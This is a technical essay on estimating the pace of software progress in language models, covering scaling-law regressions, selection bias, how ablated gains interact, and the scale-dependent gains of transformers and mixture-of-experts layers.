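Suppose an old method improves quickly at first as compute increases and then levels off, while a new one levels off later. For an easy target, the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one 10^19.5, a gain of 0.5 OOM. For a hard target near the old method's limit, the old method needs 10^26 FLOP and the new one 10^21, a gain of 5 OOMs. The methods and the time between them are the same in both comparisons, but the measured pace of progress differs by a factor of ten. For a target slightly beyond the old method's limit, the gain would be infinite.

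In the image data, the pace ranges from 0.47 OOM a year for the easiest target to 5.2 for the hardest. The spread is smaller for language models in the one comparison of this kind that Ho and colleagues made in 2024. The compute needed to match Nvidia's Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months (0.24 OOM a year), and the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months (0.61 OOM a year).

Some of the variation is noise. When models have reached a threshold only recently, the data points are few and close together in time, so a small chance difference between models turns into an enormous yearly rate. If we took the drop in compute from Grok 4 to GPT-5 at face value, software would be improving by 5x a month, or about 240-million-fold a year. In MIRI's main results, the slopes range from 0.32 to 4.48 OOMs a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the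 same threshold about a week later with much less compute.

One critic argued that the result depended too heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. MIRI's author reran the analysis without them. The weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64, and the median stayed at 1.21. The critic withdrew the specific claim but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter, and I think the spread of slopes supports that view. The median is at least less sensitive than the mean to a single outlier.

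The relevant threshold for the sum is the capability the forecaster expects at the end of the period. Nobody has reached it yet, so she can't observe how much compute today's methods would need to reach it. She has to extrapolate from lower thresholds, and should say which ones.

### When developers choose compute to suit their algorithms

Fitting a formula to many models avoids choosing a single threshold, but it brings in the selection bias that Whitfill described. To show what goes wrong, Whitfill simplifies the 2024 formula so that only data matters, and takes logarithms:

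ln L = constant − β ln D − βdt − βε

Here d is the true yearly improvement in how well algorithms use data, and ε is how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. Omitting it only adds noise if ε is unrelated to dataset size, but if the two are related, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of ε. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

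Suppose that, in the same year, one developer has ten times as much data as another and algorithms that make each token worth twice as much. Its effective data is 20 times larger, but the regression includes only the factor of ten, so it overestimates the effect of data by a factor of log 20/log 10 = 1.3.

Suppose this pattern holds throughout, datasets grow by 0.30 OOM a year, and algorithms improve by 0.20. The loss then falls by 0.50β a year. The regression attributes 1.3β × 0.30 = 0.39β of this to data, which leaves 0.11β for the passage of time. Dividing by the inflated exponent, 1.3β, gives software progress of 0.085 OOM a year instead of the true 0.20.

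If the developer with ten times the data has algorithms half as good, its effective data is only five times larger, and the estimated exponent is 0.7β. Data then appears to account for 0.21β of the yearly fall and time for 0.29β, so estimated software progress is 0.29β / 0.7β = 0.41 OOM a year, twice the true rate.

Whitfill proves that, in general, the error in estimated software progress has the opposite sign to the relation between dataset size and unobserved algorithm quality. The proof assumes that datasets have grown, that more data helps, that algorithms have improved, and that the relation is not too negative. If developers with more data had such poor algorithms that their effective data was no larger, the regression would find no benefit from data, and the ratio would be meaningless.

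It is hard to guess whether dataset size and algorithm quality are positively or negatively correlated. Organisations that are good at collecting data may be good at algorithms too, which would make the correlation positive. But a developer with better algorithms can win with a modest dataset and has less reason to pay for a large one, which would make it negative.

One comparison suggests that it may be negative and that the error may be large. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed don't have this problem, and two of them put β at about 0.37. The 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Software progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by β, so if the study's figure for that fall is right and β should be 0.37, the study overstated the rate of progress in OOMs about ninefold. With the study's own coefficients, the correction lowers progress in data efficiency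 from 0.39 OOM a year to 0.04, or from 1.6 OOMs to 0.2 over four years. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter, who also worked on the 2024 study, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues offer their own explanation, which is that about 80% of the models whose compute they knew used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in much of that range scaling laws with small and large exponents look alike. They also considered whether leaving out E had lowered the exponent, but got similar values when they included it. I don't think this comparison alone can show how much of the gap is due to selection bias.

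The simulation avoids that dispute because Whitfill chose the true answer. It sets β to 0.37 and runs 1,000 trials for each correlation between dataset size and ε. True progress is 45% a year, and the two estimates are 16.5% and 93%. These are continuous rates, equal to about 0.20, 0.07 and 0.40 OOM a year. With the spread in algorithm quality that Whitfill assumed, the software term over four years would be 0.3 or 1.6 OOM instead of 0.8.

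The same problem affects nearly every estimate that relies on existing models. Estimating k from model families that share a recipe removes some of the problem, which favours the Rosetta Stone method despite its small sample. Whitfill suggests running experiments or looking for events that changed how much compute developers had without changing their algorithms. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery might be one.

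### Why the total can be firmer than its parts

Because researchers calculate software as a remainder, its errors are tied to the errors in what they credit to compute. Let g be the yearly rise in capability, k the rise that one OOM of compute brings, and c the growth of compute in OOMs a year. Compute accounts for kc of the rise and software for the other g − kc. In OOMs:

software = (g − kc)/k = g/k − c

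total = c + (g/k − c) = g/k

The estimate of compute growth cancels out of the total. With the Rosetta Stone figures of 0.55 for g and 0.387 for k, the total, g/k, is 1.42 OOMs a year. If compute grew by 0.65, software grew by 0.77. If better records show that compute grew by only 0.50, software must have grown by 0.92, and the total is still 1.42. But the forecaster has to change both numbers. If she corrects compute to 0.50 and keeps 0.77 for software, her total falls to 1.27, an unjustified loss of 0.6 OOM over four years.

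An error in k doesn't cancel in the same way. The total is 1.2 OOMs a year with the slope from LLaMA 2 and 2.0 with the slope from LLaMA 3.1. But a forecaster who converts OOMs back into capability multiplies by k again, and if she uses the same k both times, she gets 0.55 a year with either slope. Much of the uncertainty about OOMs is therefore uncertainty about the size of the unit, and it affects a forecast of capability less than the intervals suggest.

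Selection bias works the same way. In the example with two developers and an exponent 1.3 times too large, effective data seems to grow by 0.385 OOM a year instead of the true 0.50. Dataset growth is counted directly, so the whole error is in the software term. But 1.3β × 0.385 is 0.50β, the true yearly fall in loss, so the regression fits past progress correctly even though it divides it up wrongly.

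In the 2024 study, for example, Ho and colleagues divided the software term into progress in using parameters and progress in using data, and could not show that either was different from zero. But when they refitted the formula to 1,000 random resamplings of their dataset, the two coefficients moved in opposite directions, and their sum was positive in 95% of cases. They could therefore be fairly confident that software had improved, without knowing which kind of progress was responsible.

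This protection lasts only while compute and software keep growing as they did in the past. Suppose compute growth slows to 0.2 OOM a year and software growth doesn't change. A forecaster who puts software at 0.77 will expect a total of 0.97, and one who puts it at 0.92 will expect 1.12, although both agreed on 1.42 for the past. They can't determine who is right from past totals, so forecasting a slowdown requires separate evidence of how much past growth came from compute and how much from software.

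## Testing whether software gains multiply

Past trends can show how much software has improved overall, but not whether the gains from individual improvements multiply. To find that out, researchers have to test the improvements both separately and together. Only a few groups have done this, all with small models. They disagree about how far the combined gain, in orders of magnitude, falls short of the sum of the separate gains, partly because they measured the separate gains in different ways.

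### Adding parts and removing them

A researcher can measure the effect of a single improvement by adding it to the old system or by removing it from the modern one (ablation). The two methods give the same answer if gains multiply, and err in opposite directions if they don't.

Suppose two improvements work better together than separately. The old system needs 100 units of compute to reach some score, either improvement alone reduces this to 80, and both together reduce it to 40. The true combined gain is 2.5x. Testing each improvement separately on the old system gives a gain of 1.25x for each, and a product of 1.56x. Removing either one from the new system raises the requirement from 40 to 80, which suggests a gain of 2x for each and a product of 4x.

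To see this in general, let a and b be the gains from adding each improvement alone, in OOMs, and let i be their interaction. The combined gain is T = a + b + i. Removing the first improvement leaves only b, so its measured gain is T − b, or a + i. The second one's is b + i. So:

- Sum of gains measured by adding: a + b = T − i
- Sum of gains measured by removing: a + b + 2i = T + i

When the improvements depend on each other, i is positive and removal overstates the total, whereas addition overstates it when they do much the same job and i is negative. In the earlier example, gains of 2x and 3x combined to only 4x. Removing those improvements one at a time would have given 1.33x and 2x, a product of 2.67x, which is below the actual 4x.

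For two improvements, the average of the two sums is exactly T. This also holds for larger sets as long as the improvements interact only in pairs. A researcher who can do only a few runs can therefore learn a lot by measuring both sums.

The thorough approach is a full factorial design, which tests every combination of improvements. Five improvements need 32 combinations and ten need 1,024, before any repeats. The results give the total gain and all the interactions, but they don't determine how much of that gain to attribute to each improvement, because that depends on the order in which the researcher adds them.

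The usual solution is to average each improvement's contribution over every order in which the improvements could be added, which gives its Shapley value. In the example with a combined gain of 4x, the two improvements average 0.21 and 0.39 OOM, which add up to the full 0.60. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what either improvement would do in a different system.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* used Shapley values to divide the credit for better image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024. They credited larger models and datasets with 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and better algorithms with 19%. These are shares of the fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. In OOMs of effective compute, they credited algorithms with about 42% of progress from 2014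 to 2023. The two results cover slightly different periods and use different units, so a forecaster shouldn't use shares measured in one unit to divide up gains measured in the other.

### A small transformer with its parts removed

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older ones. They measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered models could reach. A transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOP, more than eight OOMs below the compute used for GPT-3.

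They tested four changes that developers have made since the original transformer of 2017:

- a newer activation function, SwiGLU, which transforms the signals inside each layer (1.17x)
- rotary encoding, a different way of telling the model where each word stands (1.44x)
- normalisation, which keeps the signals in a steady range, moved to before each block of the network and simplified (1.87x for the move alone)
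- a different schedule for reducing the size of the training steps (less than 1.05x)

Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55x, but the modern transformer was only 1.33x more efficient than a "Retro" transformer with all four changes reversed. In a comparison between the modern transformer and an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. The product overstates the measured gain by 0.43 OOM in the first comparison and 0.44 in the second. An earlier version of the paper gave 16.66x and 6.28x for the LSTM comparison, which leaves nearly the same gap.

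The two comparisons aren't independent evidence. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9, so both the prediction and the measurement include the same step of about 6x from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. All of the excess comes from the four later changes.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the result to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the Model T, because the other parts were not built for it. Someone who tested every old part this way would overestimate how much each modern part had contributed. This means i is positive in the notation above. They call the gains sub-multiplicative. That is true when gains are measured by removing modern components, but their explanation implies that adding the same components to an old transformer one at a time would underestimate the total gain.

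The 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted to runs at many model sizes. Individual training curves, which the paper covers in a footnote, give 2.7x for the four changes and 5.9x for the whole step from the LSTM. This 5.9x is not comparable with the predicted 21.7x, because the prediction includes the 6x step from the fitted lines. On individual curves, the same step is only 5.9/2.7 = 2.2x, which lowers the prediction to 2.2 × 3.55 = 7.8x.

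| Comparison | Separate gains multiplied | Measured together | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes, fitted lines | 3.55x | 1.33x | 0.43 OOM |
| Four changes, individual curves | 3.55x | 2.7x | 0.12 OOM |
| LSTM to modern, fitted lines | 21.7x | 7.9x | 0.44 OOM |
| LSTM to modern, individual curves | 7.8x | 5.9x | 0.12 OOM |

The product of the separate gains exceeds the combined gain either way, but the factor falls from 2.7 to 1.3. The fitted lines draw on more runs and should be less noisy. However, the separate gains come from ablations at a single model size, so the individual curves are the closer match. The ablations also used 20 tokens of text per parameter, while the runs behind the fitted lines used 40.

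If the four changes interact only in pairs, the larger excess of 0.43 OOM also implies that adding each change on its own to the Retro transformer would give gains whose product is 0.5x, so at least one change would have to make the old model worse. That is possible, but the smaller excess of 0.12 OOM implies a more plausible product of about 2x and is probably closer to the true value for these four changes. An excess that small could partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each model.

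### Stacks built from the bottom up

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added improvements to scaled-down versions of GPT-2, an older model, and counted how many fewer training steps the model needed to match the baseline with each change. They tested layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which organises the attention calculation to suit the hardware.

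| Model | Layer normalisation | Rotary encoding | FlashAttention | Product | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 million parameters | 1.84x | 1.87x | 1.06x | 3.65x | 3.48x |
| About 110 million parameters | 1.42x | 1.35x | 1.00x | 1.92x | 1.80x |

The combined gain is below the product by 0.02 OOM in the smaller model and 0.03 OOM in the larger one, and even this small gap may be noise. FlashAttention makes training faster but doesn't change what the model computes, so it shouldn't reduce the number of training steps. The 1.06x gain measured for it in the smaller model therefore suggests a measurement error of about 0.03 OOM, as large as the apparent interaction.

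These results don't contradict the ablations, because the sets of changes overlap only partly and an interaction of 0.1 OOM might appear in one set and not in the other. According to a commenter on an online essay about data and algorithms, another stack, from the nanoGPT project, improved a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by about 10x with much the same changes as Gundlach and colleagues. That figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison, but a stack's total gain does depend on the baseline and on exactly which changes are included.

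Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, came closest to a full factorial design. The study covers five changes to a model with about 51 million active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token. Sengupta ran a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 combinations, each twice with different starting weights and training text. The average reductions in loss, in units called nats, were:

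- mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks: 0.098
- Muon, a newer method of updating the parameters: 0.051
- a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a cheaper kind of memory: 0.037
- extra normalisation: 0.019
- a gate on the output of the attention layers: none

The expert models also had about three times as many parameters in total, so their gain isn't purely a matter of better design.

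The large gains were mostly additive. Six of the ten pairwise interactions exceeded Sengupta's margin for noise, but the largest changed the benefit of an improvement by only about 0.024 nats. Some pairs reinforced each other and others interfered, so the interactions largely cancelled in the total. They are therefore less of a concern for a forecaster who needs only the total than for a developer deciding whether to keep one small improvement.

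The gate, for example, cut the loss by 0.019 nats when added alone to the baseline, as much as the extra normalisation did on average, but it made no difference across the tested combinations. The measured pairwise interactions are too small to explain this, because they predict almost no effect for the gate alone. Interactions among three or more changes are probably involved, and a design that runs half the combinations can't isolate them.

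Sengupta's results also can't be converted directly into OOMs. Additive reductions in loss correspond to multiplicative compute gains only while loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. That approximation may be good enough for a total improvement of about 0.2 nats, but the study didn't test it.

### Better recipes or better data

All these experiments changed the model or the training method but kept the source of the training text fixed. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) names this as a limitation of the GPT-2 experiment, which he worked on. This limitation is important because much of the software term may come from better data.

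Beren, the essayist whose post prompted the nanoGPT comment, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Beren attributes this mainly to training text and exercises that are much closer to the tasks people test. He suggested checking this by training both old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

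Researchers published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset, then trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0x (1.08 OOMs), and moving from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo-2's gave 3.7x (0.57 OOMs).

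The researchers trained one model for each combination of seven recipes and seven datasets at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They then fitted an additive model that predicts each benchmark score as an overall average plus one number for the recipe and another for the data. It explained 88% of the variance, so they concluded that the gains from recipes and data were mostly independent. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise in the scores, which the grid can't separate because each combination was trained only once.

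The 88% describes benchmark scores and doesn't show that the compute gains multiply. The yearly rates from the same experiment are a better test. Recipes improved by 1.24x a year and data by 1.51x, which multiply to 1.87x. The joint gain, from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data, was only 1.57x a year. Over six years, the joint gain compounds to 15x, while the separate data and recipe gains of 12.0x and 3.7x multiply to 44x. Multiplying overstates the joint gain by 0.47 OOM, a larger excess than any in the ablation study.

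Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the joint gain and the product of the separate gains. Within one standard deviation, the joint gain could be as high as 20x and the product as low as 26x. The reported errors don't include the effects of limited tuning, though, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain. The two results are compatible, because recipe and data effects can add up in benchmark points without adding up in OOMs if scores don't rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

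The split between data and recipes is even less certain. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English web prose. Other tests might favour other data. The comparison also doesn't count the benefit of changes that mainly keep very large runs stable. Forethought cites evidence that the benefit of filtering data shrinks as compute grows. It seems safe to say that data has been a major part of software progress in small models, but not that it is worth three times as much as recipes at the frontier.

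The ablation study can't settle this either. One of its co-authors, replying to the discussion of Beren's essay, said that the gains they measured are in loss and don't show how far better data has improved capabilities more broadly.

Experiments that test for interactions can mislead when the models start from different parameter values. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing part of a model's attention mechanism changed the benefit of one way of presenting the data. The first estimate of the interaction was −0.69. But 53 of the 140 sets of parameters the two models shared had started with different values, even though the models used the same random seed. After the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimate was +0.07, and its interval included zero.

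Data sources can also interact. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a statistical model to mixtures of 17 kinds of text, and including pairwise interactions clearly improved the fit. Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, had only a moderate effect of its own but took part in the four strongest interactions. Adding up separately measured gains from new datasets therefore has the same problem as adding up gains from changes to the model being trained.

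### Discounting a product of ablations

Forecasters should use gains measured on whole systems where possible, because a comparison of a complete 2025 system with a complete 2019 one already includes the interactions between improvements. Most of the trend estimates behind the software term use finished models, so they include these interactions too. If the 2.0 OOMs in the running example come from such a trend, these experiments give no reason to reduce them.

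If she has instead multiplied gains from separate papers, the total is probably too high, and interactions are only one reason. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing an improvement also tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. For rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues used the 1.7x gain reported in the paper that introduced it, while Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44x and cite another team that found 1.1x to 1.3x. These estimates range from 0.04 to 0.23 OOMs for one small component.

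The experiments give a rough idea of the discount for interaction alone. The share of the predicted OOMs that remained when researchers combined the improvements was:

- 90% to 96% for the additions to GPT-2
- 78% for the four transformer changes on individual curves, or 23% on fitted lines
- 71% for recipes and data together

If we exclude the 23%, which comes from the less well-matched comparison, a software term of 2.0 OOMs built from separate gains would fall to between 1.4 and 1.9. This range is a judgement based on three experiments, and a longer list of improvements has more pairs that could interact. The correction might even raise the term if the separate gains were measured by adding each improvement to an old system and the improvements depend on each other.

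Multiplying separate gains can give a useful upper bound. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their measured 7.9x gain by outside estimates of 2x for mixture-of-experts layers, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenization. They use the result, about 76x, to argue that software gains at small scale total less than 100x. Their argument still holds if the true combined gain is lower, but a forecaster who used 76x as a central estimate would then overestimate the gain.

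Dividing software into separate terms for data and algorithms, as Beren recommends, helps show where future progress might come from, but the forecaster must then account for how the two interact. In the experiment on recipes and data, the separate gains of 1.08 and 0.57 OOMs add up to 1.65, but the combined gain was about 1.18. She should enter the joint gain and use the separate ones only to explain it. All of these corrections come from runs of at most about 10^19 FLOP, nine OOMs below the 10^28 in her forecast.

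## Correcting for gains that grow with training compute

A gain measured in a small training run carries over to a large one only if the new method's line runs parallel to the old one on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens with every order of magnitude, so the gain measured at one level of compute doesn't hold at any other. The transformer, probably the most important improvement in language modelling of the past decade, seems to have produced a steeper line.

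### What a steeper line does to the sum

The reducible loss, meaning the part of the loss that more compute can remove, falls roughly as a power of training compute, and we can write it as a × C^(−α). Here a sets the height of the curve and α sets how steeply it falls. Suppose the old method has the constants a₀ and α₀ and the new one has a₁ and α₁. Effective compute, E, is the compute the old method needs to match the new one:

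a₀ × E^(−α₀) = a₁ × C^(−α₁)

Solving for E gives

E = k × C^r, where r = α₁/α₀ and k = (a₀/a₁)^(1/α₀)

log E = log k + r × log C

If the lines are parallel, r is 1 and log k is the usual constant gain. If the new line is steeper, each OOM of compute counts as r OOMs of effective compute. The software multiplier is E/C = k × C^(r−1), so it grows by r − 1 OOMs for every OOM of compute, even if nobody improves the software.

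Gundlach and colleagues estimated these constants for LSTMs and for their Retro transformer, the one with four later changes reversed. The LSTM has α = 0.067 and a = 39.7, and the transformer has α = 0.089 and a = 74.9, so r = 0.089/0.067 = 1.33 and k = 7.7 × 10^(−5). The constant k is the gain the formula would give for a run of 1 FLOP, where neither curve is meaningful, so its tiny value doesn't mean that transformers are worse.

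| Transformer's training compute | Gain over the LSTM | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.5x | 0.8 |
| 10^18 FLOP | about 60x | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | about 1,400x | 3.1 |
| 10^28 FLOP | about 120,000x | 5.1 |

The last row extends the formula to the running example and should not be taken literally. But the middle rows already show the problem for a forecaster, because the gain rises by about 1.35 OOMs between 10^18 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP even though neither method changes.

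Because the lines aren't parallel, the gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. A transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 60x. But replacing an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP with a matching transformer would reduce training compute by only about 22x, because the transformer run is much smaller and the gain shrinks with scale.

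### How firm the slopes are

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. For each design, they set the learning rate for the full runs by testing eight rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, starting from 10^16 FLOP.

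Their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. They extended the curves to the 2023 trend for notable models, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly five OOMs further. At that scale, they estimated the total gain since the LSTM at 3,360x, or 3.5 OOMs. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better split of compute between model size and data, whose gains both depend on scale, account for about 1,309x of this, or 88% of the total in logarithms. The 1,400x in the table is the same quantity, and rounding in the published constants is enough to explain the difference. The remaining 2.6x covers the four later changes to the transformer and an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts layers.

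The total is still 0.8 OOM short of the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for 2023. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could explain some of the gap, but the extrapolation may also be too high.

The four later changes hardly altered the slope, which is 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the study treats their gain as constant. But even this small difference (r = 0.093/0.089 = 1.045) would increase the gain by 0.22 OOM over five OOMs of compute.

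The curves fit the data closely, and the statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001. Even an error that small matters over such a distance. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.001, with its loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, turns the 1,400x into roughly 1,000x or 1,900x. Gundlach and colleagues tested a larger change, widening or narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, again with the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total of 3,360x then ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or from 2.7 to 4.6 OOMs. When they changed the exponent without fixing any point on the curve, the range was 17x to 2.16 million, but that test is too harsh because it also changes the losses at the scales where they had measurements.

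Tuning is probably a bigger worry than the fit. Developers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. In one small LSTM, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If similar improvements are possible at larger sizes, the true LSTM curve is steeper and r is closer to 1. The outside evidence that Gundlach and colleagues cite is mixed. Transformers also had the steeper curve in a study of speech models, but a study of several designs, including LSTM-transformer hybrids, found little difference in how loss fell with more data.

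The transformer's advantage probably grew with compute and is probably well over 100x at the scale of recent models. The 3,360x figure is not precise to three digits.

The study's figures differ between versions, so anyone quoting one should also check which version it comes from. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the ICML website still gives a total of 6,930x by 2023, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. Another widely repeated figure, 21,400x, also comes from an earlier version and covers 2017 to 2025. Because 21,400x and 3,360x come from different fits as well as different dates, comparing them does not show that software improved sixfold in two years.

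### Splitting compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers split compute between model size and training text, with no new model design. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into size, so that ten times the compute would mean about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, and trained the Chinchilla model to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to small test models, a parameter count that left out the table of word representations, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

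Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the older recommendation. They took the DeepMind formula for loss as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.54. The best split under the formula is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, with a reducible loss of 0.45. A developer who split compute well could reach 0.54 with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 3.4x. Repeating the calculation at other levels gives:

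| Compute under the older rule | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.1x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18x |

The two rules nearly coincide around 10^19 FLOP, so a researcher comparing them at 10^18 and 10^20 would have seen almost no benefit and no clear trend. The gain shrinks before it grows, so a single exponent can't describe it. At very large scales, each further OOM of compute would add about 0.5 OOM to the gain.

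The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule, but they did so only loosely. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas following the rule would have meant roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Under the same formula, switching to the best split between parameters and tokens would have reduced the compute needed by about 3x for the real GPT-3, compared with 11x for a version that followed the rule. The historical gain was therefore probably smaller than the calculated one.

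Multiplying any of these figures by the 1,309x total from LSTM to Retro transformer would count the same gain twice, because the fitted curves for the transformer already assume a sensible split.

### Other improvements measured at several scales

Sanderson and colleagues ran their GPT-2 experiments as part of a study that sorted improvements into compute-dependent ones, whose benefits appear mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. They classed these three as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding and layer normalisation, at about 1.7x each, as compute-independent.

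The evidence behind these figures varies in quality. The transformer estimate rests on translation results. For English to French, a transformer matched the best earlier system using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19. The 11x for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many ways besides their use of experts.

In the study's own experiments, sparse attention had a gain of 0.52x with about 50 million parameters, so it roughly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96x with about 110 million. The gain from multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the attention calculation, rose from 0.67x to 0.93x. The true improvement may be larger, because both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline at the bigger size, which should give a gain of at least 1x under the study's definition.

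The combined gain from the compute-independent group (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) also changed between the two model sizes, falling from 3.5x at the smaller to 1.8x at the larger, or from 0.54 to 0.26 OOM. If that decline is real, these gains depend on scale too, but shrink as it increases. Two sizes, each trained for the same fixed number of steps, aren't enough to show whether the decline would continue.

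Josephson suggests that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but a share of a product can be defined in more than one way. On a logarithmic scale, the study's own estimates give a lower share, 86% to 89%, which is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found by experiment. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimates come from different tasks and may not multiply.

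Mixture-of-experts layers are the best-studied case. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2x gain from older comparisons but said the effect of scale was uncertain. To measure this effect, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models, comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, at budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain was larger when a smaller fraction of the experts worked on each token, and at any given fraction, it rose with compute. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 2.9x at 10^18 FLOP, 4.6x at 10^20 and 7.2x at 10^22. Each OOM of compute adds about 0.10 OOM to the gain, so r is about 1.10.

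They then tested the prediction beyond the range of the fit. A model with 0.85 billion active parameters slightly outperformed a dense one with 6.1 billion when both trained on the same trillion tokens, and it used less than a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at around 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but one pair of models can't confirm the slope. The first model also needed more memory, because it had 17.5 billion parameters in total.

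Other studies agree more about the direction than the amount. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) finds that the gap between dense and expert models keeps widening with scale if the developer chooses model size and data well for each. An earlier study had predicted that experts would stop helping in very large models, but it held the number of training tokens fixed, which leaves large models badly undertrained. Forethought reads the 2024 results as a gain of 20x at 10^20 FLOP. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at the same budget, or 1.7x. These estimates range from 0.2 to 1.3 OOMs at a single level of compute, partly because they concern different numbers and sizes of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It describes conditions under which adding experts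 mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents, so r would be close to 1.

A steeper scaling line can still mean a small gain. *SMELT* (2026) describes a transformer that passes each token through its middle layers twice but keeps compute per token, total parameters and memory use close to those of an ordinary model. Its loss falls faster with compute than the ordinary model's, but it saves only 6.8% to 18.0% of the compute over the fitted range, or 0.03 to 0.09 OOM. A forecaster could safely ignore that growth over a few OOMs of training compute.

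Some gains shrink as training compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that removing low-quality text helps small runs but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A likely reason is that filtering leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat. In the notation above, r is below 1 for such an improvement, and small experiments overstate its value at the frontier. But gains from better data may not always shrink. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which choosing the right examples made the loss fall faster with scale, so the data part of the software term could grow or shrink.

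### Why the reference changes the growth rate

If gains depend on scale, the measured pace of software progress depends on the reference algorithm, sometimes completely. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same software but 4.2 times more compute than the year before. The compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at the assumed 2x when measured against dense transformers.

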